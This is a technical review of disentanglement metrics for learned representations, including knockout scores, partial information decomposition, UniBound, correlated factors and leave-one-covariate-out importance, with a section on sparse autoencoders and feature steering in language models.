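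The semi-supervised PartedVAE results on dSprites have more serious problems. Three of the five runs have identical single-unit figures, and two pairs of runs share their knockout figures. In one run, the full MLP predicts shape with 33.4% accuracy, no better than guessing, but the MLP with a unit removed gets 72.5%. Removing a unit cannot add information about shape, so either the full MLP failed to train or the two figures come from different networks. That run has a knockout score of about −19, and without it the average would be about 23 instead of 14.5.

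PartedVAE's high score on 3dshapes, 60.2, may also be inexact. Its five runs contain only three different sets of knockout figures, and one set of single-unit figures also appears in the dSprites results. After the knockout, accuracy on shape is between 13% and 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The figures for shape and object colour may have been swapped, since 13% would be plausible for ten colours. A swap would not change the average, and accuracy drops by between 51 and 64 points in every run, so the contrast with the β-VAE's 8.0 is probably real.

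On MPI3D, the full MLP for β-TCVAE gets 0% on background colour in two runs where a linear classifier gets 100%, which lowers that model's knockout score. The β-VAE results on dSprites show no sign of this problem, and the per-factor figures reproduce the published averages.

All these numbers come from the 2023 preprint. Mahon and colleagues keep the main conclusions in the abstract of the 2024 journal version but give no accuracies there, so the abstract does not resolve the discrepancies. They add that the older metrics correlate with performance on unseen combinations "to varying degrees".

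### Unseen combinations of size and shape

A disentanglement score is more useful if it predicts something else people want from a representation. For this, Mahon and colleagues chose the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar properties. Someone who has seen blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares can recognise a yellow circle, because its colour and shape are both familiar.

This way of testing disentanglement relies on the probability a model gives to combinations it hasn't seen. Suppose a size x and a shape y both occur in the training pictures, but never together. A model that has learned the joint distribution of size and shape will give the pair a probability near zero, while a model that has learned the two separately will give it the probability of x times the probability of y, which is above zero.

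For each test, Mahon and colleagues withheld every picture with a particular size and shape, such as all the smallest squares. They trained the autoencoder on the other pictures, encoded all the pictures with it, and trained an MLP to predict the factors from the encoded units. They then tested the MLP on the withheld pictures. They did this for five pairs on dSprites, six on MPI3D and eight on 3dshapes, which meant training several hundred autoencoders. They also included a seventh model, MTD, which uses labels throughout training and reserves a group of units for each factor.

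The results were mostly poor. On dSprites and MPI3D, no model's accuracy at getting both size and shape right was more than 2.3 points above guessing. On 3dshapes, the six autoencoders in the knockout experiment scored 6 to 30 points above guessing, and semi-supervised PartedVAE scored highest. MTD did no better than guessing on any dataset, although it was almost perfect when the test pictures were chosen at random.

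Results on 3dshapes also varied greatly between withheld pairs. PartedVAE without labels got both factors right on 94.5% of the pictures for one pair and on none for another, so an average over eight pairs is a rough guide to what such a model can do.

For the β-VAE on dSprites, the MLP gets both factors right 98.7% of the time on a random test set. On the withheld pairs, it gets the shape right 95% of the time but the size only 4% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. (The preprint's summary table swaps size and shape here. It also subtracts the chance rate without completing the correction, so 95% appears as 61.55.) The pattern reverses on MPI3D, where the MLP gets size right 98% of the time and shape only 11%.

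Accuracy below chance suggests that the MLP learned a misleading rule from its training data, which included the withheld shape in every size but one. It could have learned that this shape rules out the missing size, and so predicted a different size whenever the shape appeared. This would happen even if the encoder kept shape and size in separate units, in which case the entanglement would come from the MLP rather than the encoder.

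Mahon and colleagues think this possibility is unlikely to have much effect. To check, they replaced the MLP with a linear classifier, which they argue could not learn such a relationship. The linear classifier did even worse, so they conclude that the MLP was not the cause.

The check is weak for two reasons. First, the linear classifier could hardly have succeeded on dSprites, because it gets both size and shape right only about 20% of the time even on a random test set from the β-VAE. Second, a linear classifier can learn to rule out a size. If a unit indicates the shape, the classifier can give that unit a negative weight in its score for the missing size. A better control would give the MLP the true factor values, which are disentangled by definition, and withhold the same pairs. If the MLP failed on those too, its failure on the encoder's units would be weak evidence about the encoder.

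### Which scores predict success on new combinations

Mahon and colleagues correlated each disentanglement score with accuracy on the withheld pairs. Pooling the three datasets gives 18 points, one for each combination of model and dataset, and 3dshapes alone gives six. The single-unit and knockout scores are each the product of the scores for size and shape. Besides the older measures already described, they included IRS, which measures how much a unit can change when factors other than the one it encodes vary, and MED, a measure related to DCI for representations with many units.

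| Score | All datasets (18 points) | 3dshapes (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit score | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| C (from DCI) | 0.414 | 0.819 |
| MIG | 0.571 | 0.800 |
| MED | 0.566 | 0.785 |
| I (from DCI) | 0.535 | 0.740 |
| SAP | 0.311 | 0.726 |
| DCI, combined | 0.493 | 0.717 |
| Knockout score | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| IRS | 0.106 | 0.668 |
| D (from DCI) | 0.457 | 0.472 |

The single-unit score ranks first in both columns. The knockout score ranks second in the pooled data, but on 3dshapes it falls below MIG and five other older scores. The claim that the new scores predict performance better than the old ones therefore holds in both columns only for the single-unit score.

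The pooled figures are hard to interpret because 12 of the 18 points come from dSprites and MPI3D, where every model performed close to guessing on the withheld pairs. Mahon and colleagues say that correlations within those two datasets would be uninformative. When the points are pooled with those from 3dshapes, the figures mostly reflect whether a score is higher on 3dshapes, where the task was easier.

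On 3dshapes, the knockout correlation depends on the two versions of PartedVAE, whose size-and-shape knockout scores are 17.0 and 13.6. The other four models score between 0 and 0.17, too close together to rank, so the correlation shows only that the two PartedVAEs scored higher and also did better on the new combinations. The PartedVAEs' knockout figures are also among those with repeated rows. By the formula in the preprint's appendix, a correlation of 0.710 with six points has a p-value of about 0.11, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The single-unit correlation is narrowly significant, but its p-value is given as just under 0.033 in the appendix and below 0.01 in the main text.

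Mahon and colleagues expected the knockout score to be less predictive, because it also penalises additional copies and entangled encodings of a factor, which need not harm a later predictor. They compare this with DCI, where D is also less predictive than C and I. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that success on new combinations is a poor way to validate a knockout test. A test for hidden second sources could work perfectly and still correlate weakly with performance on a task that those sources don't affect.

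### Does disentanglement help with new combinations?

In an earlier paper, *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about the link between disentanglement and new combinations. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3dshapes, withheld some combinations, and tested whether the models could redraw the missing pictures. The models succeeded when the gap in the training data was small, such as ellipses of one size range in one corner at certain angles, but failed when it was larger. In one test, the training pictures included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right, and none of the models could draw the missing squares properly.

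The degree of disentanglement did not affect whether the models succeeded, but it changed how they failed. The more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape instead of the square. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, which are perfectly disentangled, but the decoder still could not draw the withheld combinations.

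Mahon and colleagues object that redrawing a picture tests the decoder as well as the encoder, and that comparing pixels is a poor way to judge the result. A decoder might fail to draw a square on the right even if the encoder had represented it correctly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues later set out to separate encoder failures from decoder failures in *Lost in Latent Space*. Tonnaer found some support for the objection in a VAE trained with limited information about how its inputs transform. Its encoder often represented new combinations meaningfully even when the decoder struggled to redraw them.

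Both sets of results show that autoencoders usually fail on withheld combinations. They differ on whether more disentangled autoencoders fail less, and the evidence from Mahon and colleagues that they do comes almost entirely from six models on 3dshapes.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) helps explain why separate units may not be enough. Liang, Qian and colleagues trained networks to draw a single bright spot at given horizontal and vertical coordinates. Separate input units encoded the two coordinates, so the input was disentangled by construction. The training positions formed a square ring, so the networks saw every horizontal and every vertical coordinate, but not the pairs that would put a spot in the centre.

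When given the coordinates of a spot in the centre, the networks drew several spots, because they combined memorised pictures that had the right horizontal coordinate with others that had the right vertical one. Liang and colleagues traced the problem to later layers, which mixed the two coordinates together again. The networks did much better when changes to the architecture or the training data forced them to turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels before combining them. These networks produced pictures, so the result does not transfer directly to an MLP that predicts size and shape. But it shows that a network can entangle factors that arrive in separate units, which is the concern about the MLP in the new-combinations task.

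In a second 2025 study, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets, including dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D. The objection about decoders doesn't apply to classifiers. The classifiers had labels for the factors, but most struggled in the hardest tests with familiar values, where a test picture might share only one relevant factor value with any training picture. When more of the values could match, most models were close to perfect on dSprites and 3dshapes.

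On MPI3D, a standard ResNet-18 network got 41.6% of the new combinations right, while a version with a separate network for each factor got 70.8%. A lighter design that separated only the first layer and the final classifiers got 54.0%. Separate networks keep the factors apart throughout the processing that leads to each prediction, whereas a disentangled autoencoder separates them only in its list of units. The results therefore support keeping factors apart, but they don't show that a higher knockout score would produce the same benefit.

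The choice of factors matters as well. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear, and identifies factors that interact as the difficult case. Camposampiero and colleagues found that shape and size were a consistently difficult pair for most of their models. Mahon and colleagues withheld only combinations of shape and size, so the same autoencoders might do better on an easier pair, and the ranking of the scores might change too.

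## Splitting information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Very different codes can have the same knockout score. The clean three-unit code scores 1, and so does the XOR-only code when z1 or z2 is the matched unit, although only the clean code has a unit that carries the factor by itself. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, also compare one unit with all the others, but they measure mutual information instead of training predictors. This lets them separate the reasons why losing a unit might matter.

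Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts. Here the target is a factor g, and the two sources are a single unit and the block of all remaining units ("rest").

- U_unit, the unique information of the unit, is available from the unit and not from the rest.
- U_rest is available from the rest and not from the unit.
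- R, the redundancy, is available from either one separately.
- S, the synergy, is available only from the two together.

Three equations link these amounts to mutual informations that a tester can compute:

I(g; unit) = U_unit + R

I(g; rest) = U_rest + R

I(g; all) = U_unit + U_rest + R + S

In a representation that is disentangled in the strong sense, all the information about g is in U_unit and the other three terms are zero.

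### What a knockout removes

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

I(g; all) − I(g; rest) = U_unit + S.

The left side is the information lost when the unit is removed, which is the knockout score measured in bits instead of accuracy. The right side has two parts, and the loss alone doesn't show how large each one is. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) states this identity for every two-source decomposition, however one defines the four terms.

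The three-unit codes show how it works. All figures are in bits.

| Code | Removed unit | I(g; unit) | I(g; rest) | I(g; all) | Lost | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | z0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unique to the unit |
| Hidden XOR | z0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Redundant |
| Plain copy | z0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Redundant |
| XOR only | z1 or z2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Synergistic |
| XOR only | z0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unique to the rest |
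| Bent | z0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unique to the unit |

In the XOR-only code, removing z1 loses the whole bit. But z1 alone carries no information about g, so its unique information is zero and the entire loss is synergy. The code passes the knockout test because the test counts synergy as part of the unit's contribution.

Synergy here means information that requires both the removed unit and the rest. The hidden XOR has none, even though the code is built on an XOR, because both halves of the XOR are in the rest. The rest therefore has the bit on its own. The removed unit, z0, has it too, so the bit is redundant.

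*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) points out that if a source holding one half of an XOR gains the other half, the synergy drops from one bit to zero. The paper describes the synergy as turning into redundant information. In its example, though, the second source still has only one half, which gives no information about the XOR by itself, so the bit is unique to the source with both halves. It becomes redundant only if the second source also carries the factor, as z0 does in the hidden XOR.

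Finding redundancy doesn't show whether the remaining units hold a plain copy of the information or encode it as an XOR, so the tester still needs the linear probe.

Some codes store information only in combinations of units, yet have no synergy between any single unit and the rest. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes information that any two of three units provide but no single unit does. For example, let g be 0, 1 or 2, let r be a random number from the same set, and store r, r + g and r + 2g, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Each unit alone carries no information about g, but any two determine it. Removing one unit therefore loses nothing, and the decomposition assigns all the information to the rest.

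### UniBound

Tokui and Sato want a score that rewards only unique information. The three equations don't determine U_unit, but subtracting the second from the first gives

I(g; unit) − I(g; rest) = U_unit − U_rest.

If U_rest cannot be negative, U_unit is at least as large as this difference. Their metric, UniBound, uses the difference as a guaranteed minimum, replacing negative values with zero:

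UniBound(g) = max over units of max(0, I(g; unit) − I(g; rest)) / H(g)

The final score is the average over factors. For the XOR-only code, the difference is 0 − 1 for z0 and 0 − 0 for z1 and z2, so UniBound is 0. UniBound is 1 for the clean and bent codes and 0 for the hidden XOR and the plain copy. The knockout test gives the same result only when combined with the single-unit score.

The mutual information gap (MIG) has the same form, but it subtracts the information in the second-best unit instead of that in all the other units together. The other units together have at least as much information as any one of them, so UniBound is never higher than MIG. The difference between the two scores is the extra information in the other units combined, which MIG misses because it subtracts the information in only one of them.

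UniBound chooses the best unit for each factor separately, so two factors can share a unit. Mahon and colleagues found the same flaw in older metrics, and the knockout test avoids it by matching each factor to a different unit. Suppose one unit takes four values, one for each combination of two shapes and two colours, and the other units are noise. UniBound gives both factors a perfect score of 1. The knockout test has to match one factor to a noise unit, whose removal does not lower accuracy, so the average score is 0.5. Tokui and Sato noticed that factors could share a unit. In their experiments, UniBound never chose one unit for more than two factors, and the overall score was low whenever two factors shared one.

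### Why the terms are intervals

With four unknowns and three equations, one degree of freedom remains. Van Santen and colleagues describe it as a transfer. Subtracting some amount from each of the two unique terms and adding the same amount to both redundancy and synergy leaves all three mutual informations unchanged, so measuring them can't determine how much to transfer.

The transfer has limits if no term may be negative. Tokui and Sato derive bounds from this requirement. Writing D for I(g; unit) + I(g; rest) − I(g; all), which equals R − S, they get:

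| Term | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| U_unit | max(0, I(g; unit) − I(g; rest)) | I(g; unit) − max(0, D) |
| R | max(0, D) | min(I(g; unit), I(g; rest)) |
| S | max(0, −D) | min(I(g; unit), I(g; rest)) − D |

The three intervals always have the same width, because every transfer changes each term by the same amount. The width is zero if either source has no information about the factor, or none beyond what the other provides. All the three-unit codes meet this condition, so each has an exact decomposition.

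For an AND code, the split depends on the definition of redundancy. Suppose the factor is 1 only when two independent coin tosses are both 1. Each toss gives 0.311 bits about the factor, and together they give 0.811. These totals don't show how much of the information from the two tosses is the same, so redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5. Van Santen and colleagues compare established definitions on this case and find redundancies of 0, 0.082 and 0.311 bits.

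The intervals can also be wide for a code that many researchers would accept. One example is a pair of units that store the sine and cosine of an angle, with 40 evenly spaced orientations. Knowing the sine narrows almost every angle to two candidates, so the sine carries about 4.4 of the 5.3 bits, as does the cosine. Redundancy is then between 3.4 and 4.4 bits, and the sine's unique information is between 0 and just under 1 bit. The code is disentangled in the weaker sense, but its UniBound is 0, compared with a knockout score of about 0.5. Replacing the single unit with the pair in the UniBound formula would raise the score to 1.

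### The disagreement over definitions

A definition of redundancy would replace the intervals with exact values, but Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. In an early dispute, the sources were two independent coin tosses and the target was the pair of results. Williams and Beer's measure gives one bit of redundancy, because each toss supplies one bit. Critics objected that the two bits are about different tosses, so the measure compares amounts of information instead of content.

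Many later definitions fix this case, but no definition can have every property researchers want. Rauh and colleagues proved an early result of this kind, again with an XOR. Their sources are two coin tosses and the XOR of the two, and the target is all three values. They require that when a target consists of just two sources, the redundancy equals their mutual information. This requirement produces three separate terms of one bit each, but the target has only two bits, so another term has to be −1 bit or lower.

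That contradiction needs at least three sources, so Tokui and Sato avoid it by always grouping the remaining units into one source. But *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) and the review by Liardi and colleagues both show that, even with two sources, redundancy cannot follow the chain rule of ordinary information theory without giving up other basic properties.

 

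For a composite factor such as position, the redundancy about the whole therefore need not equal the redundancy about horizontal position plus whatever vertical position adds. The proof in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* needs non-negativity only in two extreme cases, one of which is a source that has no information about the target and so can share none.

The dispute affects one of Tokui and Sato's results, that UniBound is a guaranteed minimum. This guarantee fails under nine of the 19 definitions that Liardi and colleagues compare, because those nine allow negative terms even with two sources. Some designers of these definitions interpret a negative term as misinformation. The identity for the knockout loss still holds, because it follows from the three equations alone.

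### Two entanglement attacks

To check that UniBound detects what MIG misses, Tokui and Sato take a disentangled code and deliberately entangle it. Their redundancy attack keeps the original units z and appends a mixed, noisy copy:

attacked code = (z, αQz + ε)

Q is a matrix that rotates or reflects the code without stretching it, ε is random noise with variance 1, and α sets the strength of the copy. With five units, each added unit equals 0.6 times one original unit minus 0.4 times each of the other four, all multiplied by α, plus noise.

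The synergy attack adds noise to the original units and appends the noise itself:

attacked code = (z + αQε, ε)

As α grows, each original unit becomes useless on its own for recovering z. The whole code still allows exact recovery, because it includes the appended noise, which can be subtracted like the key of a one-time pad.

Tokui and Sato calculate the scores exactly for a toy model with five independent, normally distributed factors, each stored in its own unit with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The table evaluates their formulas at several strengths. The last column shows the information lost by removing the factor's own unit, on the same scale. Scores can exceed 1 because the factors are continuous.

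| α | MIG, redundancy attack | UniBound, redundancy attack | MIG and UniBound, synergy attack | Loss on removal, synergy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 0.24 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.63 |
| Limit | 1.47 | 0 | 0 | 1.63 |

MIG barely changes under the redundancy attack, even when the copy is perfect. The original unit has about 3.3 bits of information about its factor, while the best added unit has only about 0.3 because it mixes in the other four factors. MIG subtracts only that 0.3. Together, the five added units can undo the mixing and recover all 3.3 bits, so UniBound falls to 0.

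This attack is easier to detect than an XOR. The mixing is linear, so a linear probe on the remaining units could reverse it, and a knockout test with a linear predictor would succeed. The attack shows the weakness of checking units one at a time, but it doesn't test whether a score can detect nonlinear encodings.

The synergy attack is a continuous version of the XOR-only code. MIG and UniBound both correctly fall to 0, but the loss from removing the factor's own unit stays at its maximum, because the remaining units contain only the other factors and the noise. An ideal knockout test would therefore give the attacked code the same score as the original at every attack strength.

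### Results on trained autoencoders

Tokui and Sato trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and JointVAE on dSprites and 3dshapes. Each autoencoder had six units, all continuous except for one categorical unit in JointVAE. They trained each model eight times and kept the best half of the runs for each metric, so the scores are somewhat better than the average over all runs.

They then labelled each factor by its intervals. "Disentangled" means that the lower bound on unique information is above the upper bounds on redundancy and synergy. "Redundant" and "synergistic" mean that both bounds on that term are clearly higher than those on the other. "Flat" covers everything else, including cases where all three terms are small. These are the labels for dSprites:

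| Factor | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | JointVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Flat | Redundant | Flat | Redundant |
| Size | Synergistic | Redundant | Disentangled | Redundant |
| Orientation | Synergistic | Flat | Synergistic | Redundant |
| Horizontal position | Synergistic | Redundant | Disentangled | Redundant |
| Vertical position | Synergistic | Redundant | Disentangled | Redundant |

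β-TCVAE disentangles position and size but encodes orientation synergistically. Tokui and Sato suggest that orientation may be inherently hard to disentangle in dSprites, because the designers chose the zero-degree position of each shape arbitrarily.

FactorVAE encodes four of the five factors redundantly. It gets a higher MIG than β-VAE on dSprites but a low UniBound, so its units share little information in pairs and much more as a group. The redundancy is surprising because FactorVAE's training penalises dependence between units. Redundancy requires dependence, since its lower bound, max(0, D), can't exceed the mutual information between the unit and the rest. Tokui and Sato conjecture that the second network, which estimates the dependence during training, detected it between pairs of units but missed it in larger groups. The hidden XOR has this structure, since its three units are dependent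 as a group even though any two of them are independent.

Synergy does not require dependence between units. The three units of the XOR-only code behave like independent coin tosses, so a penalty on dependence would not affect that code. Reducing synergy may therefore require a different change to training than reducing redundancy.

JointVAE's redundancy may come from a training setting. Its objective pushes the units to carry a fixed, fairly large amount of information about the picture, and dependence between units accounted for more than half of that amount. When this target was lower, redundancy was low.

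In the earlier knockout test, Mahon and colleagues found a 72-point drop for horizontal position in a β-VAE on dSprites, which suggested that the factor was close to disentangled. The β-VAE column shows that Tokui and Sato label the same factor synergistic in their β-VAEs. The two findings are compatible because a large drop can come from synergy, but they come from different networks.

On 3dshapes, Tokui and Sato find wall and object colour redundant in all four models, which fits the accuracy drops of less than two points that Mahon and colleagues measured for those factors in a β-VAE. The results agree less well on floor colour. Tokui and Sato label it disentangled in every model except JointVAE, but in Mahon and colleagues' β-VAE its accuracy can have fallen by at most about 14 points. Differences in training could explain this, since Tokui and Sato found that scores varied much more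 between training runs than between repeated evaluations of one network.

They also applied the redundancy attack to their best β-VAE and β-TCVAE. Two older metrics did not change, MIG fell slightly, and UniBound fell sharply.

### Computing information or training predictors

Both methods need pictures with known factor values. Tokui and Sato's method also needs the encoder's probability density, a formula for how likely each list of unit values is for a given picture. A VAE supplies one. To estimate I(g; rest), they draw sample lists and compare two averages of that density, one over pictures with the same factor value and one over all pictures. They also assume that each factor has discrete, equally common values.

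The estimate requires no training, and because each unit has its own bell curve, leaving out a unit only means omitting one term from a sum. However, with 10,000 samples and the 737,280 pictures of dSprites, one estimate takes more than seven billion evaluations of the density.

The knockout test works with any encoder, including one that outputs exact values and has no density. It requires two trained predictors per factor, and its result depends on how well they learn. Mutual information does not depend on predictor training, but it includes information that no practical predictor could extract.

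*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) uses predictive V-information, a quantity that lies between the two. It replaces each entropy in the mutual information with the lowest average log loss that any predictor in a chosen class, V, can achieve. The two informative units of the XOR-only code have zero V-information about g if V contains only logistic regressions, but the full bit if V contains suitable MLPs. A knockout test that recorded log loss instead of accuracy would estimate how much V-information is lost in a removal.

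Gutknecht and colleagues provide some evidence that information loss in bits tracks loss of accuracy. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five neurons each, and rounded the activations to eight levels so they could compute the information directly. For each neuron, they calculated the share of information about the digit that its removal would lose. They then set the neuron to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. The share of information lost and the fall in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72, while common measures of a neuron's importance, such as the size of its weights, mostly failed to predict the fall.

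The correlation comes from networks whose other weights stayed fixed, however, and not from newly trained predictors as in a knockout test.

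## Correlated factors: when the remaining units predict without entanglement

The codes examined so far store unrelated factors, but factors in real data are often correlated. A network trained on photographs of fruit could keep shape in one unit and colour in another, and a predictor could still infer a good deal about shape from the colour unit, because a yellow fruit is probably a banana or a lemon. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, use this example to show that when factors are related, even a perfect encoder has units that carry information about more than one of them. A knockout test on that encoder gives a low score because shape and colour are correlated in the photographs, and the tester may wrongly attribute the score to entanglement in the network.

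### A perfect code with a low score

Suppose that half the pictures in a collection show squares and half show circles, that half are red and half blue, and that 80% show either a red square or a blue circle. The network stores shape in z1 and colour in z2, without error. After the tester removes z1, the new predictor can still get the shape right 80% of the time by predicting "square" for every red picture and "circle" for every blue one. Corrected for chance, this accuracy is 0.6, so the knockout score is 0.4 instead of 1. If the share of pictures showing a red square or a blue circle is p, with p at least one half, the perfect code scores 2(1 − p), which is 0.1 when p is 95%.

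A network that really does store a second copy of shape can get the same result. Suppose shape and colour are unrelated, and the network's spare copy of shape is noisy and right 80% of the time. The knockout score is again 0.4 and the single-unit score is again 1, so the two scores can't distinguish this faulty network from the perfect one.

Measuring in bits makes the false alarm smaller but doesn't remove it. Colour supplies 0.28 of the one bit about shape, so removing z1 loses the other 0.72. MIG and UniBound both score this perfect code 0.72 for shape.

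Dependence among three factors can distort the knockout score more. Suppose a collection contains only small red squares, large blue squares, large red circles and small blue circles, in equal numbers. Size is then the XOR of shape and colour. A perfect code gives each factor its own unit, but any two units determine the third, so the knockout score is 0 for all three factors. Checking the factors in pairs would not reveal this dependence, because any two are independent.

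These three units hold the same values as the hidden XOR code in the worked example, which stored g, r and g XOR r. That code was entangled because r was a meaningless random bit. Here r is colour and g XOR r is size, so the code is perfectly disentangled. To tell whether a network encodes size or computes shape XOR colour, testers would need a picture that the collection lacks, such as a large red square. A network that encodes size would register the square as large, while the other would register it as small.

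This objection doesn't undermine the image results of Mahon and colleagues. dSprites has one image for every combination of factor values, and Almudévar and Ortega describe the factors in dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D as independent by design. Correlated factors therefore can't explain why the β-VAE's remaining units could still identify shape. The objection matters for datasets that weren't designed to make the factors independent.

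### Metrics tested on encoders with known answers

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied how other metrics behave in such conditions. They sampled factors and computed the units from them by formula instead of training encoders, so they knew in advance which representations were good. A typical experiment had five factors and 1,000 samples.

They mainly studied the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which 25 of the 62 papers they surveyed used. Like the knockout test, MCC matches each factor to a different unit, but it chooses the matches by correlation and then averages the correlations of the matched pairs. They also tested R² (the share of the factors' variance that a predictor can explain from all the units), D from DCI, MIG and several newer metrics, but not the knockout score.

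| Condition | Encoder | Metric | Correct score | Score obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor correlation rises from 0 to 0.99 | One unit per factor | MIG | 1 throughout | Falls from about 0.8 to 0.2 |
| Highly correlated factors | Linear mixture of factors | MCC | Well below 1 | Up to 0.97 |
| Nine of ten factors dropped | One perfect unit | MCC | Below 1 | 1 |
| Ten times as many units as factors | Separate group of units per factor | MCC | 1 | About 0.65 |
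| Ten times as many units as factors | Linear mixture of factors | D | Well below 1 | About 0.80 |
| One unit for every two samples | Random numbers | MCC | 0 | 0.83 |

MIG and MCC err in opposite directions when factors are correlated. MIG marks down a perfect encoder, as the knockout score does, whereas MCC rewards a mixed one. Joshi and colleagues show why with two units that both store the sum of two factors. If the factors have equal variance and correlation ρ, each unit's correlation with each factor is

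√((1 + ρ) / 2).

This is 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.95 when ρ is 0.8. It approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1, even though the two units remain identical mixtures of the factors.

The random encoder scores high for a different reason. MCC matches each factor to the best of many units, and with few samples some unit will correlate with the factor by luck. A knockout test should be less prone to this error because it measures accuracy on unseen examples.

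Joshi and colleagues' experiment with dropped factors comes closest to a knockout. They stored some of ten factors perfectly and left out the rest. When the factors were independent, R² roughly equalled the share of factors kept. When they were correlated, R² was higher because the predictor partly recovered the dropped factors from the retained ones. Deleting one unit from a perfect encoder creates the same situation, so when factors are correlated, a knockout test can falsely indicate entanglement.

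Several weak correlations together can predict a factor better than any one of them alone. If ten normally distributed factors all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, any one of them explains 25% of another's variance, but nine together explain 45% of the tenth's. A tester who looks only at pairs of factors will underestimate how much the remaining units can predict.

Joshi and colleagues also made one factor depend jointly on two others, for example as their product. Dropping that factor loses no information, yet every metric wrongly treated the loss as if the factor had been independent. In a knockout test, however, missing the relationship would prevent a false alarm, because a perfect code keeps its high score unless the predictor can work out the missing factor from the other two. The flexible predictor needed to detect hidden XOR encodings is therefore also the most likely to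 cause a false alarm when the data itself contains XOR relationships.

The study covers only continuous factors and deterministic encoders. Shape is discrete and a VAE's outputs are random, so the study's figures don't apply directly to the autoencoder experiments.

### Correlated concepts in language models

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the correlation between factors in text. They generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for four factors: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could then make positive sentiment occur more often with the science domain, for example. They fed the sentences to the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and looked for the factors in the models' activations.

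They compared two main kinds of tool. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only a small number of units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a usually longer list of features, only some of which are active for any given input. They trained both on the correlated sentences but tested them on 1,007 sentences with no built-in correlations, so a tool that had learned only the correlation would gain nothing from it.

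Ordinary linear probes, trained with labels, got a clearly higher MCC than the sparse autoencoders. The probes' scores stayed steady until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5, and then declined. The sparse autoencoders got a high D and a low C, so most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Sparse probes typically needed at least ten of these features before adding more stopped helping much. Knocking out a single feature would therefore probably leave a concept easy to predict, even with uncorrelated sentences and a purely linear encoding.

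Mueller and colleagues then tested the effects of changing the features, a technique called steering. They set one feature to five times its maximum training value, ran the rest of the language model, and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts had changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in all other concept values. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings. At 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine values, so each averages about half the intended change.

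Raising the correlation in the training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to these side effects in most settings, so the correlation is unlikely to be their main cause. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so in that sense the features did act separately.

The steering results show a limit that applies even to a perfectly balanced knockout test. D was high for these features because each was useful for predicting only one concept, yet changing a feature still altered several concepts. Likewise, a high knockout score is evidence about where a predictor can read a factor. To learn whether changing the unit affects only that factor, a tester would have to intervene on the unit.

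### The same problem in statistics

The knockout score has the form of a standard measure from regression called leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO. A covariate is an input variable, such as age in a model that predicts income. In the procedure that *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced, the analyst removes one covariate, fits the model again and measures how much the prediction error rises. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes the measure for any loss function:

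LOCO_j = average of (loss without covariate j − loss with all covariates)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, LOCO is the full accuracy minus the accuracy without covariate j. This is the knockout score when the units are the covariates and the factor is the outcome.

Correlated covariates cause the same trouble in LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call it correlation bias and illustrate it with the linear model Y = βX + θZ + noise. The LOCO importance of X is β²γ², where γ² is the part of X's variance that Z cannot predict. If X has variance 1 and is linearly related to Z with a correlation of 0.9, γ² is only 0.19. X's importance is then 81% lower than it would be if X and Z were uncorrelated, even though β is unchanged. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that two perfectly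 correlated variables both get zero importance, however well they predict the outcome.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes this sensitivity to refitting, because the new model can recover the lost information from the correlated variables. The knockout test relies on this effect to detect duplicates, so it retrains its predictor.

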